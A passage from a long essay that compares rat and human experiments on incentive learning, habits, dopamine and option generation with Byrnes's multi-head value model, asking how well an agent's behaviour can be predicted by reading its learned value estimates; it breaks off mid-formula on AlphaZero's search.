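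The rats in Lopez and colleagues' experiment with two solutions instead selectively reduced the action whose outcome was worth less in their current state. Incentive learning apparently allowed them to evaluate a specific action by its result, which takes more than a general increase in motivation.

### When past experience is close enough

The learned guess should also work for a reward that resembles something the animal has tried in the same state. Byrnes reports that Shipley and Colwill (1996) repeated the experiment on the shift from hunger to thirst with more dilute sugar water. Unlike the rats in the original experiment, theirs favoured the sugar-water action immediately, without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they tried the dilute solution.

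Their explanation is that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. The rats had already learned the value of plain water when thirsty, and that value extended to the weak sugar water. Concentrated sugar water was too different from plain water for the value to extend to it. This fits Byrnes's account well, because the overall guess is the output of a learned function, and such functions usually treat similar inputs alike.

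It also makes the account harder to test. If rats adjust at once, one can say they had met something similar before, and if they don't, that nothing they had met was similar enough. To rule out such after-the-fact explanations, researchers would have to measure separately how similar the drinks seem to rats, for example by teaching the rats something about plain water and testing whether they apply it to each sugar solution.

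Byrnes admits that the rats in the salt experiment may also have relied on the learned guess. They had probably been slightly short of salt now and then, and some of their food had probably tasted slightly salty. They could have learned that a salty taste is good when salt is lacking and applied this to much saltier water. In that case, their behaviour would depend on experience even if they had never before been severely deprived of salt or tasted strong salt in that state.

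Byrnes considers generalisation less likely than an innate response, based on other experiments. What a rat learned from mild saltiness would also have to outweigh at least 50 unpleasant experiences with that lever. This objection isn't decisive, because a brain might well generalise this way if its guess gave enough weight to the feeling of lacking salt. Comparing rats with different early diets could help. If adult rats react to the lever the same way however salty their early food was, generalisation becomes less plausible.

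Where experience is necessary, an observer needs to know the animal's history as well as its present needs. *On the origin of the reward function* cites Balleine's result as evidence that animals have to learn which states make an outcome desirable. The weights for some needs may therefore be innate, while the effective weights for others depend partly on what the animal has eaten and drunk.

### Dayan and Berridge's model-based account

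Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain the salt result without Byrnes's division between an innate circuit and a learned guess. In their account, an animal stores a cached value from past experience and uses it without working out what the outcome is worth now. The salt lever's cached value was negative, and nothing had happened to improve it before the test. The rats must therefore also have remembered that the lever meant salt, separately from how unpleasant the salt had been. Dayan and Berridge use the term model-based evaluation for predicting the outcome itself and then assessing its present worth.

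Such a model could be very simple if, as Pavlov suggested, a cue activates some of the brain's sensory response to the outcome it predicts. If the lever partly produces the brain's response to salt, whatever makes salt attractive to a salt-deprived rat could make the lever attractive too. The rat wouldn't have to imagine a sequence of events.

They make a similar argument about the formula by Zhang and colleagues that scales a cue's reward value by a factor that depends on need. To apply the factor for salt, the brain has to know that the expected reward is salt. It also has to separate that reward from the rewards expected later, because the factor changes only the immediate reward. A single cached total contains neither piece of information, so using the formula requires at least a small model.

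The prediction depends on how much of the future the model covers. Suppose cue A is followed by cue B, which comes with salt, and γ is 0.9. If salt is normally worth −3, the cached values are −3 for B and −2.7 for A. When the rat becomes short of salt, salt is worth +3. A full model recalculates both values, giving +3 for B and +2.7 for A. If need changes only the immediate reward, B rises to +3, but A stays at −2.7 because its value comes from B's old cached value. The rat would then avoid A and approach B.

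Dayan and Berridge cite evidence that resembles the more limited version. When experimenters change a food's value, animals' responses to a cue that directly preceded the food usually change at once, but their responses to a cue that gained its value through another cue change less. They think actions may show a similar gradient, with those furthest from the reward changing least. The same pattern would result if visceral predictions have a short reach, as Byrnes claims.

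Byrnes objects to calling the salt response model-based for two reasons. First, he thinks the term covers things that have little in common, since it applies both to an innate rule that makes salt attractive when the body needs it and to a learned model of the world that can predict, for example, that jumping into a lake will ruin a phone. The brain acquires the two differently and keeps them in different places, and only the learned model makes predictions. Second, the usual contrast treats habits as "model-free", but he thinks the cortex uses its model for habitual thoughts as well as for plans.

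Dayan and Berridge's own paper contains evidence for Byrnes's view. They report that rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they have learned when they become short of salt, so planning with a cortical model can't be necessary. They suggest that evolved circuits below the cortex might do the revaluing. The finding is also a slight problem for Byrnes, because his predictors mostly take thoughts in the cortex as their input. In these rats, the salt predictor would have to get its input from elsewhere.

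Learned changes of value may depend more on the cortex. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* describes incentive learning in mice and identifies a role for the orbital frontal cortex. The study included mice that visited the training context without receiving sucrose and mice that received sucrose in their home cage, which helps to separate the effects of the sucrose and the surroundings.

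Drugs also affect the two processes differently. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, and a cue for a reward then no longer made the rats approach the food more or work harder. Dayan and Berridge cite this study among others as showing that incentive learning proceeds normally under such a drug. That supports the existence of two routes, but it is a problem for any version of Byrnes's account in which dopamine has to train the overall guess.

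Dayan and Berridge discuss Daw and colleagues' alternative explanation of incentive learning. On this view, a thirsty rat's model assigns a higher value to sugar water, but with great uncertainty, because the rat has never been in this situation. A stored habit is more certain, so it controls the lever until the rat has tried the drink. On Byrnes's account, the part of the brain that plans doesn't have the new value at all. Lopez and colleagues' rats had only four sessions of lever training, which seems few for a habit to dominate, though Daw and colleagues' theory doesn't give an exact number.

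Byrnes concedes that the argument about the term "model-based" is partly about wording. Dayan and Berridge say that nobody has produced a complete algorithm for the salt response, and they leave open whether it works only for cues that come just before the outcome. An observer needs to know whether it does, because a change of need would immediately affect distant plans under a full model but not under a short-range forecast.

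### Reweighting distant plans

If Byrnes is right about how quickly visceral predictions fade, reading the food forecast and its weight is useful mainly when food is close. In the full-rat example, the innate circuit changes the total by 20 at the point of eating but by only 0.02 ten steps earlier. An observer who knew that the rat was full and that it had a strongly negative weight on eating would wrongly expect it to ignore the lever.

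The overall guess is a much better predictor at that distance. Byrnes gives the example of someone whose crush will go out with them once they have a proper job. Two months later, they are checking the spelling in a cover letter. The hope of romance makes this tedious task worth doing, but it doesn't make their heart race. The overall guess for the task would be positive, while the forecasts of a racing heart or blushing would be near zero, so none of these readings would identify romance as the motive.

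This seems to conflict with Byrnes's 2021 proposal, in which changing a weight immediately changes the value of both long-term goals and immediate pleasures. In his football example, the value of watching a match should fall as soon as the reward for being admired is gone.

Reweighting visceral predictions couldn't achieve that. Turning on a football match doesn't produce a forecast of being admired in the next moment, so there is nothing to reweight. Reweighting also couldn't quickly correct an overall guess that isn't split by source. If watching football has a stored value of 3.5, of which 3 originally came from admiration and 0.5 from the company of friends, the guess contains only the total, so learning would have to reduce it gradually.

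Having a separate value head for each drive keeps the contributions separate, even when the rewards are far off. One head would have learned the 3 from admiration and another the 0.5 from company. Setting the weight on admiration to zero would immediately reduce the value of football from 3.5 to 0.5, before the agent played another match. The claim that long-term goals change immediately is therefore sound for an agent with these heads, as long as it evaluates plans by the weighted sum of the heads.

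The lever experiments suggest that rats don't control their actions this way. If a rat's food head were 10 at the point of eating and lost only 5% per step, it would still be about 6 ten steps away, and a weight of −1 on a full stomach would make the total about −6. The rat would stop pressing the lever as soon as it was full, even if it had never eaten the pellets while full, but Balleine's rats kept pressing. This result also counts against the Reward Bases model of Millidge and colleagues as a complete account of lever pressing, because in that model a change of need immediately affects long-range heads.

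The rat brain might still have drive-specific value heads. They might have little influence on lever pressing, or the brain might have to learn some of their weights through incentive learning. But the experiments give no reason to assume that a brain can redirect its distant plans by changing a few innate weights.

An engineer can build drive-specific value heads, as Byrnes proposed, but keeping an overall value estimate alongside them could bring the delay back. Suppose an agent learned while hungry that a plan was worth 6, and the food head now contributes −6 because the agent is full. Adding the overall estimate gives a total of 0 instead of −6, so the plan would beat any alternative with a negative total, although the agent no longer needs food. To get an immediate change, the engineer would have to leave the overall estimate out of the sum or make it depend on the same adjustable weights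 as the heads.

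## Habits that persist after their outcome loses value

Some of Lopez and colleagues' rats had never tasted a drink without being thirsty, so they kept pressing for it when they no longer needed it. After long practice, an animal may also keep pressing a lever that used to deliver a food, even though it has learned that the food is no longer worth having. Someone reading the critic's outputs could predict this if the animal's brain has stored a high value for pressing, but might not be able to if it has stored only a tendency to repeat the action.

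### The devaluation test

In a devaluation test, an animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then remove the lever and make the food less desirable, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats the food. Finally, they return the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing produces no food. An animal that had been pressing to get the food should press less from the start. If an animal presses as much as one whose food has kept its value, its pressing apparently doesn't depend on the food's current value.

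A companion test keeps the food's value the same but changes whether getting it depends on pressing. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues explain that researchers call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when the outcome loses value or no longer depends on the action, and habitual if it does not.

In *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Byrnes cites Adams (1982) as an early demonstration that overtraining, which means repeating an action far more often than the animal needs to learn it, can make lever pressing insensitive to devaluation. Even with the same food and equally thorough devaluation, the amount of practice can determine whether the rat presses less.

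A rat can fail the test without having formed a habit. It may have forgotten which action produced which food, or never have tried the food in its new state. To make a good case for habit, experimenters have to show that the animal knows the food's new worth and that animals with less practice do adjust.

### A value stored with the action

In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that habits run on cached values. For an action a that brings its reward immediately in situation s, the update is

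Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r − Q(s, a))

where Q is the cached value, r is the reward and α is the learning rate. If pressing has repeatedly brought a reward of 10, Q settles near 10. Suppose the experimenters now make the food worth −5. Nothing in the formula changes until the rat presses again, so Q is still 10 when the test begins. *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* describes this kind of learning as retrospective, because it depends on the history of rewards and ignores what the action will bring now.

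Rats with little practice do adjust when the outcome loses value, so this account needs a second system that predicts the outcome. In Daw and colleagues' theory, that system loses control of behavior as practice makes the cached value more certain.

Byrnes offers his own explanation, using the example of someone walking to a shelf for candy. The person's thought has two parts, the walk and the candy, and at first only the candy is appealing. After many trips, temporal-difference learning has moved some of the candy's value to the walk. The thought of walking to the shelf is now attractive by itself, and the person may set off without remembering why. Byrnes explains the behavior of Adams's rats the same way. He thinks they came to like pressing the lever and pressed it without having the food in mind.

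If he is right, someone who could read the whole critic could predict the habitual press, because the overall estimated value of pressing would be high just before the rat pressed. As with the cover letter, though, that estimate wouldn't show where the value came from, and the forecast of eating might be close to zero.

An artificial agent with drive-specific value heads would behave differently, and its response would depend on how the food was devalued. Suppose its food head gives the lever 10 and its nausea head gives it 0, with weights of 1 on food and −1 on nausea. If the agent eats its fill and the food weight drops to −0.2, the lever's total falls from 10 to −2, and the agent stops pressing however much it has practised. If the food instead makes the agent ill, the agent is still hungry afterwards, so the food weight stays at 1. The nausea head learns to respond to the food but has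 had no chance to learn about the lever, so pressing still totals 10. An observer who read both heads would predict the behaviour correctly in each case, as long as the agent acted on the sum.

Rats evidently don't work this way. Balleine's rats kept pressing the lever when they were full. The agent with these heads would also fail the illness test, even after very little training, unless it predicted that pressing the lever leads to food and the food to nausea.

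### Strength from repetition alone

There is an older idea of habit in which value plays no part. A stimulus triggers the action directly, and the animal doesn't evaluate anything. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, turned this idea into a computational model in which each action grows stronger because the agent has recently taken it. A simple rule of this kind is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + β(1 − H(s, a)) for the action taken

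H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + β(0 − H(s, a)) for every other action

where H is the strength of the habit and β is its learning rate. Reward appears nowhere. If H for pressing is 0.6 and β is 0.1, one more press raises it to 0.64, whether the press brings food, nothing or a shock.

The model in *Habits without values* is insensitive to devaluation, as overtrained rats are. It also accounts for why habits form faster under some reward schedules than others, and for perseveration, the tendency of people and animals to repeat their last choice in tasks that involve a series of choices.

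Such a habit system can't learn on its own which actions are worthwhile. It needs a goal-directed system that chooses actions for their value, and it learns from that system's choices as well as its own. If the goal-directed system keeps choosing to press a lever for food, the habit system learns to choose that too. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe this as passing a behaviour from one system to the other.

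In one simulation, an agent can take action A, which pays off half the time, or action B, which never does. After 1,000 trials the odds swap. The goal-directed system soon rates B higher, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the agent has chosen B consistently for some time. The agent's choices come from a weighted combination of the two systems. As the habit grows, the weight on the goal-directed values falls, then recovers after the swap. To predict the agent's choices during this period, an observer would need the habit strengths and the weight between the systems as well as the values.

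*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a variant of the rule in which the default policy still gets no reward signal of its own, but learns from the probabilities that the controlling policy assigns to each action rather than from the action the agent takes. If the controlling policy picks the left lever 70% of the time, the default policy learns from the 0.7 rather than from the individual choices.

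Miller, Ludvig and colleagues also argue from anatomy. Inactivating particular parts of the striatum and prefrontal cortex makes an animal's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed, so the two kinds of control seem to depend on separate circuits. But cached values and values computed by looking ahead tend to involve overlapping brain regions, mostly those that matter for goal-directed behaviour. If habits depended on cached values, we would expect to find those values mainly in the habit circuits. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues acknowledge that some studies do find the two kinds of value in separate places, so the argument is suggestive rather than conclusive.

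### A choice between two levers

Both accounts predict that an overtrained rat will fail an ordinary devaluation test, so that test can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ if the rat has practiced one action more but received larger rewards for another.

Suppose a rat trains with two levers that are never available together. It presses the left lever 100 times for 2 units of food each time, and the right lever 20 times for 10 units each time. The experimenters then make the food worthless and offer both levers at once, but neither lever delivers anything. A system that looked ahead would rate both levers at 0, so we assume it has no preference and habit determines the choice. All values and strengths start at 0, α is 0.1, and β is 0.02.

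| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 presses for 2 units | 20 presses for 10 units |
| Cached value, Q | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Habit strength, H | 0.87 | 0.33 |

On the cached-value account the rat goes to the right lever, and on the value-free account it goes to the left. The lower rate for habit doesn't cause this difference. With β at 0.1, the strengths would be 1.00 for the left lever and 0.88 for the right, so the rat would still go to the left on the value-free account.

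The two accounts also differ in what happens next. On the cached-value account, each unrewarded press reduces the right lever's value by a tenth, so it falls below the left lever's after 15 presses. The rat then presses both levers, and both values shrink towards zero. On the value-free account, each press of the left lever makes the next one more likely, and twenty more presses raise the habit's strength from 0.87 to 0.91. The habit would never fade on its own, and the rat stops only because the goal-directed system regains control and selects other actions.

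An observer who read the overall value of each lever would predict that the rat will press the right-hand one. If the rat's habits were value-free, that prediction would be wrong even though the observer had read the values accurately.

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect of frequency in people in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. They varied how often participants made a response while keeping value constant or varying it separately. Responses made more often in training became stronger habits in the test, as the value-free account predicts. But this kind of habit had little relation to value-based measures of habit. The result supports repetition as one source of habit but doesn't rule out an influence of cached values. It also raises some doubt about whether researchers who use different tests are studying the same thing.

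### Dopamine that follows actions

The bracketed term in the value-free rule, 1 − H, is large when the agent does something it rarely does in that situation and small when it does what it usually does. Researchers call this an action prediction error. If the brain learns habits from such errors, some neurons should signal them, and that signal should not depend on reward.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal with these properties in mice. A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. To get water, it then had to go to the left or right port, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail (rear) of the striatum in 10 mice and in the ventral striatum in 7. Dopamine in the ventral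 striatum rose with reward and dipped without it. Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and the outcome made almost no difference.

A signal that only tracked movement would look much the same, so Greenstreet and colleagues tested whether the response depended on how predictable the movement was. The response shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in speed and turning angle couldn't explain the decline. It was also smaller when a mouse repeated the action it had just taken after the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement again produced a larger response. Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on the response.

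The researchers then triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side as the mouse made its choice after hearing the tones. Over the session, mice increasingly chose the opposite side. The stimulation had no effect on the trials in which it occurred, so it didn't push them there directly. It also didn't seem to be rewarding, since mice showed no preference for a place where they received it, and it didn't bias them when they chose freely between ports. Triggering dopamine release in the ventral striatum did make mice come to prefer a port in that free choice. Dopamine in the tail therefore seems to strengthen the link between a sound and a movement, as the value-free rule requires.

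Their computer model suggests how control might shift with practice. A value-free system, which had only action prediction errors, never learned the task because it repeated its own random choices. A system with a critic and an actor, which holds the action tendencies, learned the task on its own. Adding the value-free system sped up learning, but only after the agent had started to favour the right responses. If the actor's tendencies decayed once rewards were no longer surprising, the value-free system gradually took over.

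The mice showed a similar pattern. Inhibiting neurons in the tail hardly affected their choices early in training, but the effect grew once they chose correctly more than about 65% of the time. Silencing the whole region in expert mice impaired their performance.

In the model, the critic still holds the correct value for each sound after the takeover, but it could mislead an observer who uses it to explain behavior. As long as the water is worth having, the habitual action is also the one with the highest value, so the observer predicts every choice correctly, though possibly for the wrong reason. The mistake would become visible only when the water lost its value or the critic learned that the other port was better.

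Greenstreet and colleagues' main experiments didn't test whether mice would keep choosing a port after losing interest in water. They note that models with action prediction errors explain why habits survive devaluation, but their own evidence is about how the mice learned. The tail of the striatum may also be a special case. It receives input about sounds, and other laboratories have found that its dopamine responds to threats, a response Greenstreet and colleagues saw in the same mice. Lever-press habits depend on a different region, the dorsolateral striatum. Movement-related dopamine occurs there too, and Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that it may carry the same kind of error.

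### Errors that people repeat

In people, a slow learning process that ignores outcomes may operate long before a habit in the everyday sense forms. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with a total of 594 participants. In most of them, people saw pictures one at a time and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each, with truthful feedback after every press. Each block contained two to six pictures, and each picture appeared 10 to 15 times. People could hold the answers for two pictures in working memory, which briefly stores what someone has in mind, but with six they had to rely more on slower learning.

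Collins looked at which wrong key people pressed when they got a picture wrong. Each picture had two wrong keys. Someone who learned from negative feedback should avoid the one they had already tried, so a new mistake should more often involve the other. People showed this tendency when there were few pictures. With six pictures, it nearly disappeared in four of the five datasets that included that many. In two datasets, it reversed late in learning with the larger sets, and people mostly repeated the mistakes they had made most often.

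Models that combined working memory with ordinary value learning couldn't reproduce this pattern, even if the value learner ignored negative feedback. The model that fitted best had a slow process that treated "incorrect" exactly like "correct". If a response has a strength of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, an ordinary value learner lowers the strength to 0.45 after a wrong answer, while Collins's process raises it to 0.55, because the person has pressed that key once more for that picture. Her model also allowed wrong answers to strengthen a response less than right ones, but never to weaken it.

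In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, a slow process like this, which strengthens choices through repetition, performed at chance on its own, however good the better option was. When working memory guided half of the decision, the agent chose the better option more often, the slow process strengthened that choice, and the tendencies it acquired looked much like those of a value learner. In experiments with only two options, results attributed to value learning may therefore have come from repetition.

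The same model also fitted best in a version with unreliable feedback, in which the correct key earned positive feedback 92% or 77% of the time, though that dataset had only 34 participants. Collins cautions that a model with value learning added as a third process fitted less well but could also reproduce the errors, and that other tasks might reveal a contribution from value. Participants also saw each picture only a dozen or so times, far less practice than an overtrained lever press involves, and the outcomes were never devalued. Her result shows that repetition without value can shape human choices early on, which makes it more plausible that repetition also builds habits over months.

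Other recent modelling offers broadly similar but inconclusive evidence. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* uses models that combine reward learning with a separate habit-like process that ignores outcomes. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) studied a large dataset of human reward learning and concluded that successful models need flexible memories of past events, which a gradually updated reward prediction can't provide. Their co-authors include Nathaniel Daw and Kevin Miller, whose earlier work underlies the cached-value and value-free accounts respectively. If they are right, a single number per action, whether Q or H, may be too simple to describe what people store.

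### Overtraining people

De Wit and colleagues (2018) and a multi-laboratory study by Pool and colleagues (2022) both found it hard to produce habits in people by overtraining. If practice alone made people insensitive to outcomes, researchers could easily show it by training one group much longer than another, devaluing the reward, and finding that the group with more training carried on. Nebe and colleagues say that human habits pervade everyday life but are extremely hard to elicit in the laboratory.

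Some studies estimate that between a third and a half of human behaviour is habitual. But people can do something often, quickly and without thinking, and still stop when it is no longer worthwhile. Making coffee every morning is a habit in the everyday sense, yet most people don't make it when the milk has gone off. Laboratory participants have also just been told that one of the rewards is now worthless, and they have little else to think about. A habit may exist but be overridden by goal-directed control, which these conditions favour.

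How thoroughly the experimenters devalue the reward may also matter. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue for a reward makes people or animals more inclined to take an action that earns the same reward. Strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted this tendency, but weak or incomplete devaluation, such as letting participants eat their fill of one food, didn't affect it. These actions come from cues rather than overtraining, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the results suggest that an action's insensitivity to devaluation isn't fixed and can depend on how bad the outcome has become.

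The failed attempts to produce habits are encouraging for predicting behaviour from values, because they suggest that an adult who has learned that an outcome is worthless, and has time to consider this, will usually act accordingly even after much practice.

### Too little time to reconsider

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) found that habit dominated when people had to respond fast, and that goal-directed behaviour replaced it when they had longer, according to Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*. In many of the experiments that found no habits, practice may therefore have created habits that participants had time to suppress.

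Wagner and colleagues studied the conflict under a constant deadline. Their 60 participants had 600 milliseconds to press the key for whichever of four positions lit up. In half the blocks, the positions followed a 12-item sequence that repeated about 280 times over two days, and participants were mostly unaware of it. On 15% of trials, participants could choose between two lit positions. One paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and participants knew which positions were better. In the sequence blocks, one of the two was always the next position in the sequence, so the practised movement sometimes led to the better option and sometimes to the worse one.

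Participants chose the better option on about 85% of these trials overall. Practice clearly influenced their choices. Compared with blocks without a sequence, they chose the better option more often when it continued the sequence and less often when the sequence led to the worse option, though even then they chose it on most trials.

The simplest of Wagner and colleagues' models shows what a reader of values would miss. It learns a value for each position with the ordinary rule, and it measures repetition by counting. If someone has just pressed two particular keys, the repetition score for a third key is the share of past occasions on which they followed those two keys with it. The probability of choosing the better option is

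p = σ(θ_Q ΔQ + θ_R ΔR)

where ΔQ is the better option's advantage in value, ΔR is its advantage in repetition, each θ is a weight, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Take a ΔQ of 0.6, the difference between 80% and 20%, and invented weights of 3 on value and 0.8 on repetition. On value alone, p is 86%. If the sequence favours the better option, with a ΔR of 0.9, p rises to 93%. If the sequence favours the worse one, ΔR is −0.9 and p falls to 75%. An observer who knew only the values would predict the same choice each time and would be wrong more often in a conflict.

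Models with the repetition score fitted the choices better than models that only weighted values differently in each kind of trial. Half of the participants also showed substantial evidence of changing how much they relied on the habit when it conflicted with the better option. So the weight on repetition may depend on circumstances, as the weight on food depends on hunger.

Wagner and colleagues object to models that simply mix the two systems. If the goal-directed system must finish its calculation before every action, these models don't easily explain why habitual actions should be faster. One answer is that a habit gives one response a head start. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence accumulates with random variation until it reaches a boundary for one response or the other, and a head start means starting closer to one boundary. Wagner and colleagues found that the starting point shifted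 when the habit and the goal agreed.

The same idea shows why a deadline could matter in a conflict. Suppose evidence for the better option accumulates at an average rate of 0.5 per unit of time, with a standard deviation of 1 over the same unit. A hurried person decides when the evidence is 1 unit from neutral in either direction, and an unhurried person waits until it is 2 units away. The habit moves the starting point half a unit towards the worse option.

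| | No habit | Habit favours the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 73% choose well | 46% choose well |
| Unhurried | 88% choose well | 79% choose well |

With these invented numbers, the habit changes the most likely choice only for the hurried person. Someone who ignored the habit when predicting the unhurried person's choices would make more errors, but would still be right to bet on the better option. Wagner and colleagues never varied the deadline, so their results don't show that time pressure is necessary. Hardwick and colleagues' finding is better evidence that it is.

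### When habit should defeat a prediction

Long repetition is probably necessary for such a habit but not sufficient. On the value-free account, the habit's strength depends on how often the agent has taken the action in that situation, including all the times it had good reason to. An observer could count these for an artificial agent or an animal watched from birth, but rarely for a person. On the cached-value account, the size of past rewards also matters, and the overall value estimate would already reflect it.

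The cues also have to stay the same for a habit to persist. Greenstreet and colleagues' expert mice made more errors when white noise replaced a familiar tone, and their dopamine responded as though the movement were unexpected again. Wagner and colleagues give the example of someone who brushes their teeth automatically on entering the bathroom in the morning but not later in the day. With stable cues, a habit can last a long time. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on monkeys showing that links between a stimulus and an action in the corresponding part of the brain survive for more than 100 days without reward.

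Time to think is the condition that an observer can most easily check. A practised driver who takes the usual turn towards the office on a Saturday had only a second or two to notice the mistake. If the same person sits at home deciding where to go, their present values should be a much better guide to what they will do. Byrnes accepts in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* that an agent whose weights have just changed may sometimes act from force of habit, though he expects it to drop an unappealing thought after considering it. If the agent acts before evaluating the thought, the weighted sum has no influence on what it does.

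## Which actions the learned policy proposes

An agent that evaluates every thought before acting can still miss its best option, because the weighted sum ranks only the options that come to mind. In Byrnes's model of the brain, these options come from the Thought Generator, which learns from past rewards what kinds of thoughts tend to turn out well. When the agent's needs change, the weighted sums can change immediately while the Thought Generator still proposes mostly the same options.

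### One thought after another

Byrnes thinks people and other vertebrates compare many of their options in sequence. A thought, in his sense, is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex, and "go to the gym" and "go to the café" would need different patterns in the same neurons. He compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that stores many patterns but can settle into only one at a time. Small patches of cortex can hold the beginnings of several ideas at once, and these compete until one spreads and becomes the thought. The brain then compares that thought with the next one.

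His example is a fish swimming home to its cave. At a fork in the kelp, it thinks of turning right to a reef, and the Steering Subsystem judges that idea. If the reef seems worse than the cave, the fish thinks of the cave again and swims on, perhaps after a slight twitch to the right. An observer who knew the totals for the cave and the reef could predict which way the fish would turn. But if the fish never thought of the reef, it would go to its cave however good the reef was.

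Recordings from monkeys fit the idea of sequential comparison. Herd, Krueger and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making*, discuss an experiment in which Rich and Wallis used activity in the orbitofrontal cortex to decode which of two options a monkey was representing. The signals for the two options alternated, with one weak when the other was strong. But the experimenters supplied both options, so the result doesn't show how an animal comes up with its own.

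In *Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive demands* (2026), rats foraged among patches where the chance of reward kept changing. Their hippocampus represented alternative paths in proportion to the paths' current relative value, and these representations predicted the rats' next decisions. If the signals correspond to options the rat is considering, those options track changes in value fairly well. However, the experiment changed where reward was likely, and a change in the rats' needs might affect the options more slowly.

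### Two agents with the same heads

For the agent with weights of 1 on food and 0.5 on rest, eating totals 4.5 and a nap totals 1.5. A tiring walk to an orchard, with a food head of 7 and a rest head of −1, totals 6.5, so it is the best plan. The agent might think of five plans, one after another, and act on the best. If each thought has a 30% chance of being the orchard, the orchard comes up at least once 83% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it comes up only 5% of the time. One agent could therefore usually walk to the orchard while another with identical heads and weights hardly ever did.

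Their past needs could explain the difference. The policy learns from the total prediction error, so it learns which plans were good under the weights during training. Suppose the second agent was always exhausted then, with a weight of 8 on rest. A nap totalled 24 and the orchard −1, so the policy learned to propose naps. The heads learned only the amounts of food and rest, which were the same for both agents.

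The policy can avoid some of this if bodily state is one of its inputs. An agent that has often been hungry and often been exhausted can learn to think of orchards when hungry and beds when exhausted. In a state that was new to the agent, the policy would still fail to propose good actions, just as the overall value guess is inaccurate in a new state before incentive learning.

The actions people think of also seem to depend on what has generally worked. In *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016) propose that people first think of actions that have been valuable in the past, whatever the present context, and then plan with only those few candidates. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, a later version of the work, reports nine experiments with 3,972 US residents and concludes that people generate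 the candidates using cached values. Someone cooking for a guest who can't eat wheat might think of three pasta dishes and then a risotto, reject the pasta, and never think of a curry that the guest would have liked more.

### When good proposals weaken the evaluation

Herd and colleagues built a simulated brain that separates proposing plans from judging them. The Proposer, which represents an area of the cortex, suggests one plan. The Predictor forecasts the plan's result and value, and the Actor, which represents the basal ganglia, accepts or rejects it. The Critic compares the outcome with the expected one and uses the difference to train the Proposer and the Actor, but it has no part in the choice.

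The model had to find which of five plans would achieve a goal, such as getting food, in one of ten situations. After each rejection the Proposer suggested another plan, and the model stopped after five. There were four possible goals, which made 40 pairs of situation and goal, and Herd and colleagues kept four of these pairs out of training for testing.

| Version of the model | Right on the new pairs |
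|---|---|
| With a trained Proposer | 62.9% |
| With plans suggested at random | 93.7% |

The full model had chosen correctly on 93% of the pairs it trained on, so the drop on new pairs was large. Herd and colleagues trace the drop to the Actor. By the end of training, the Proposer's first plan was right about 60% of the time, and the Actor had learned to accept first plans readily. On the new pairs the first plan was right only 30% of the time, about chance, but the Actor still tended to accept it. Evaluation still helped. If the Actor accepted the first plan whenever it was right, the model also ended up choosing correctly in nearly half of the cases where the first plan was wrong. The model with random suggestions had learned to be more selective, though it considered more plans before each decision.

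An observer of the full model might expect the Actor to reject a plan because its predicted value is low, but the Actor might accept it. To predict this, the observer would have to know how readily the Actor accepts plans, which depends on how good earlier proposals were. The model is small and abstract, with 975 units, and Herd and colleagues designed it to consider plans one at a time. It shows one way evaluation can fail, but not how often this happens in a brain.

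Practice may also let some proposals skip evaluation. *Basal ganglia role in learning rewarded actions and executing previously learned choices* (Mulcahy, Atwood and Kuznetsov, 2020) simulates a loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia first learned which option brought reward. Direct connections within the cortex then strengthened until the basal ganglia's learned connections were redundant. Those learned connections became important again only when the reward moved to the other option. In such a system, a judgement based on new needs might come too late to stop a practised action.

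### When the agent consults the critic

Artificial agents differ in whether they use the critic when choosing an action. To predict an agent's behavior, an observer who can read every critic head also needs to know whether the agent does this.

| Design | What picks the action | Effect of changing a head's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by value | The highest weighted sum | Immediate |
| Search guided by a policy | A search that uses both policy and value | Immediate for the options the search reaches |
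| Ordinary actor-critic | The policy alone | None until further training |

AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, is the best-known example of a search guided by a policy. As Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues explain in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), its neural network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the position's value. Before moving, the program simulates many continuations. At each position in a simulation it follows the move with the highest

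Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

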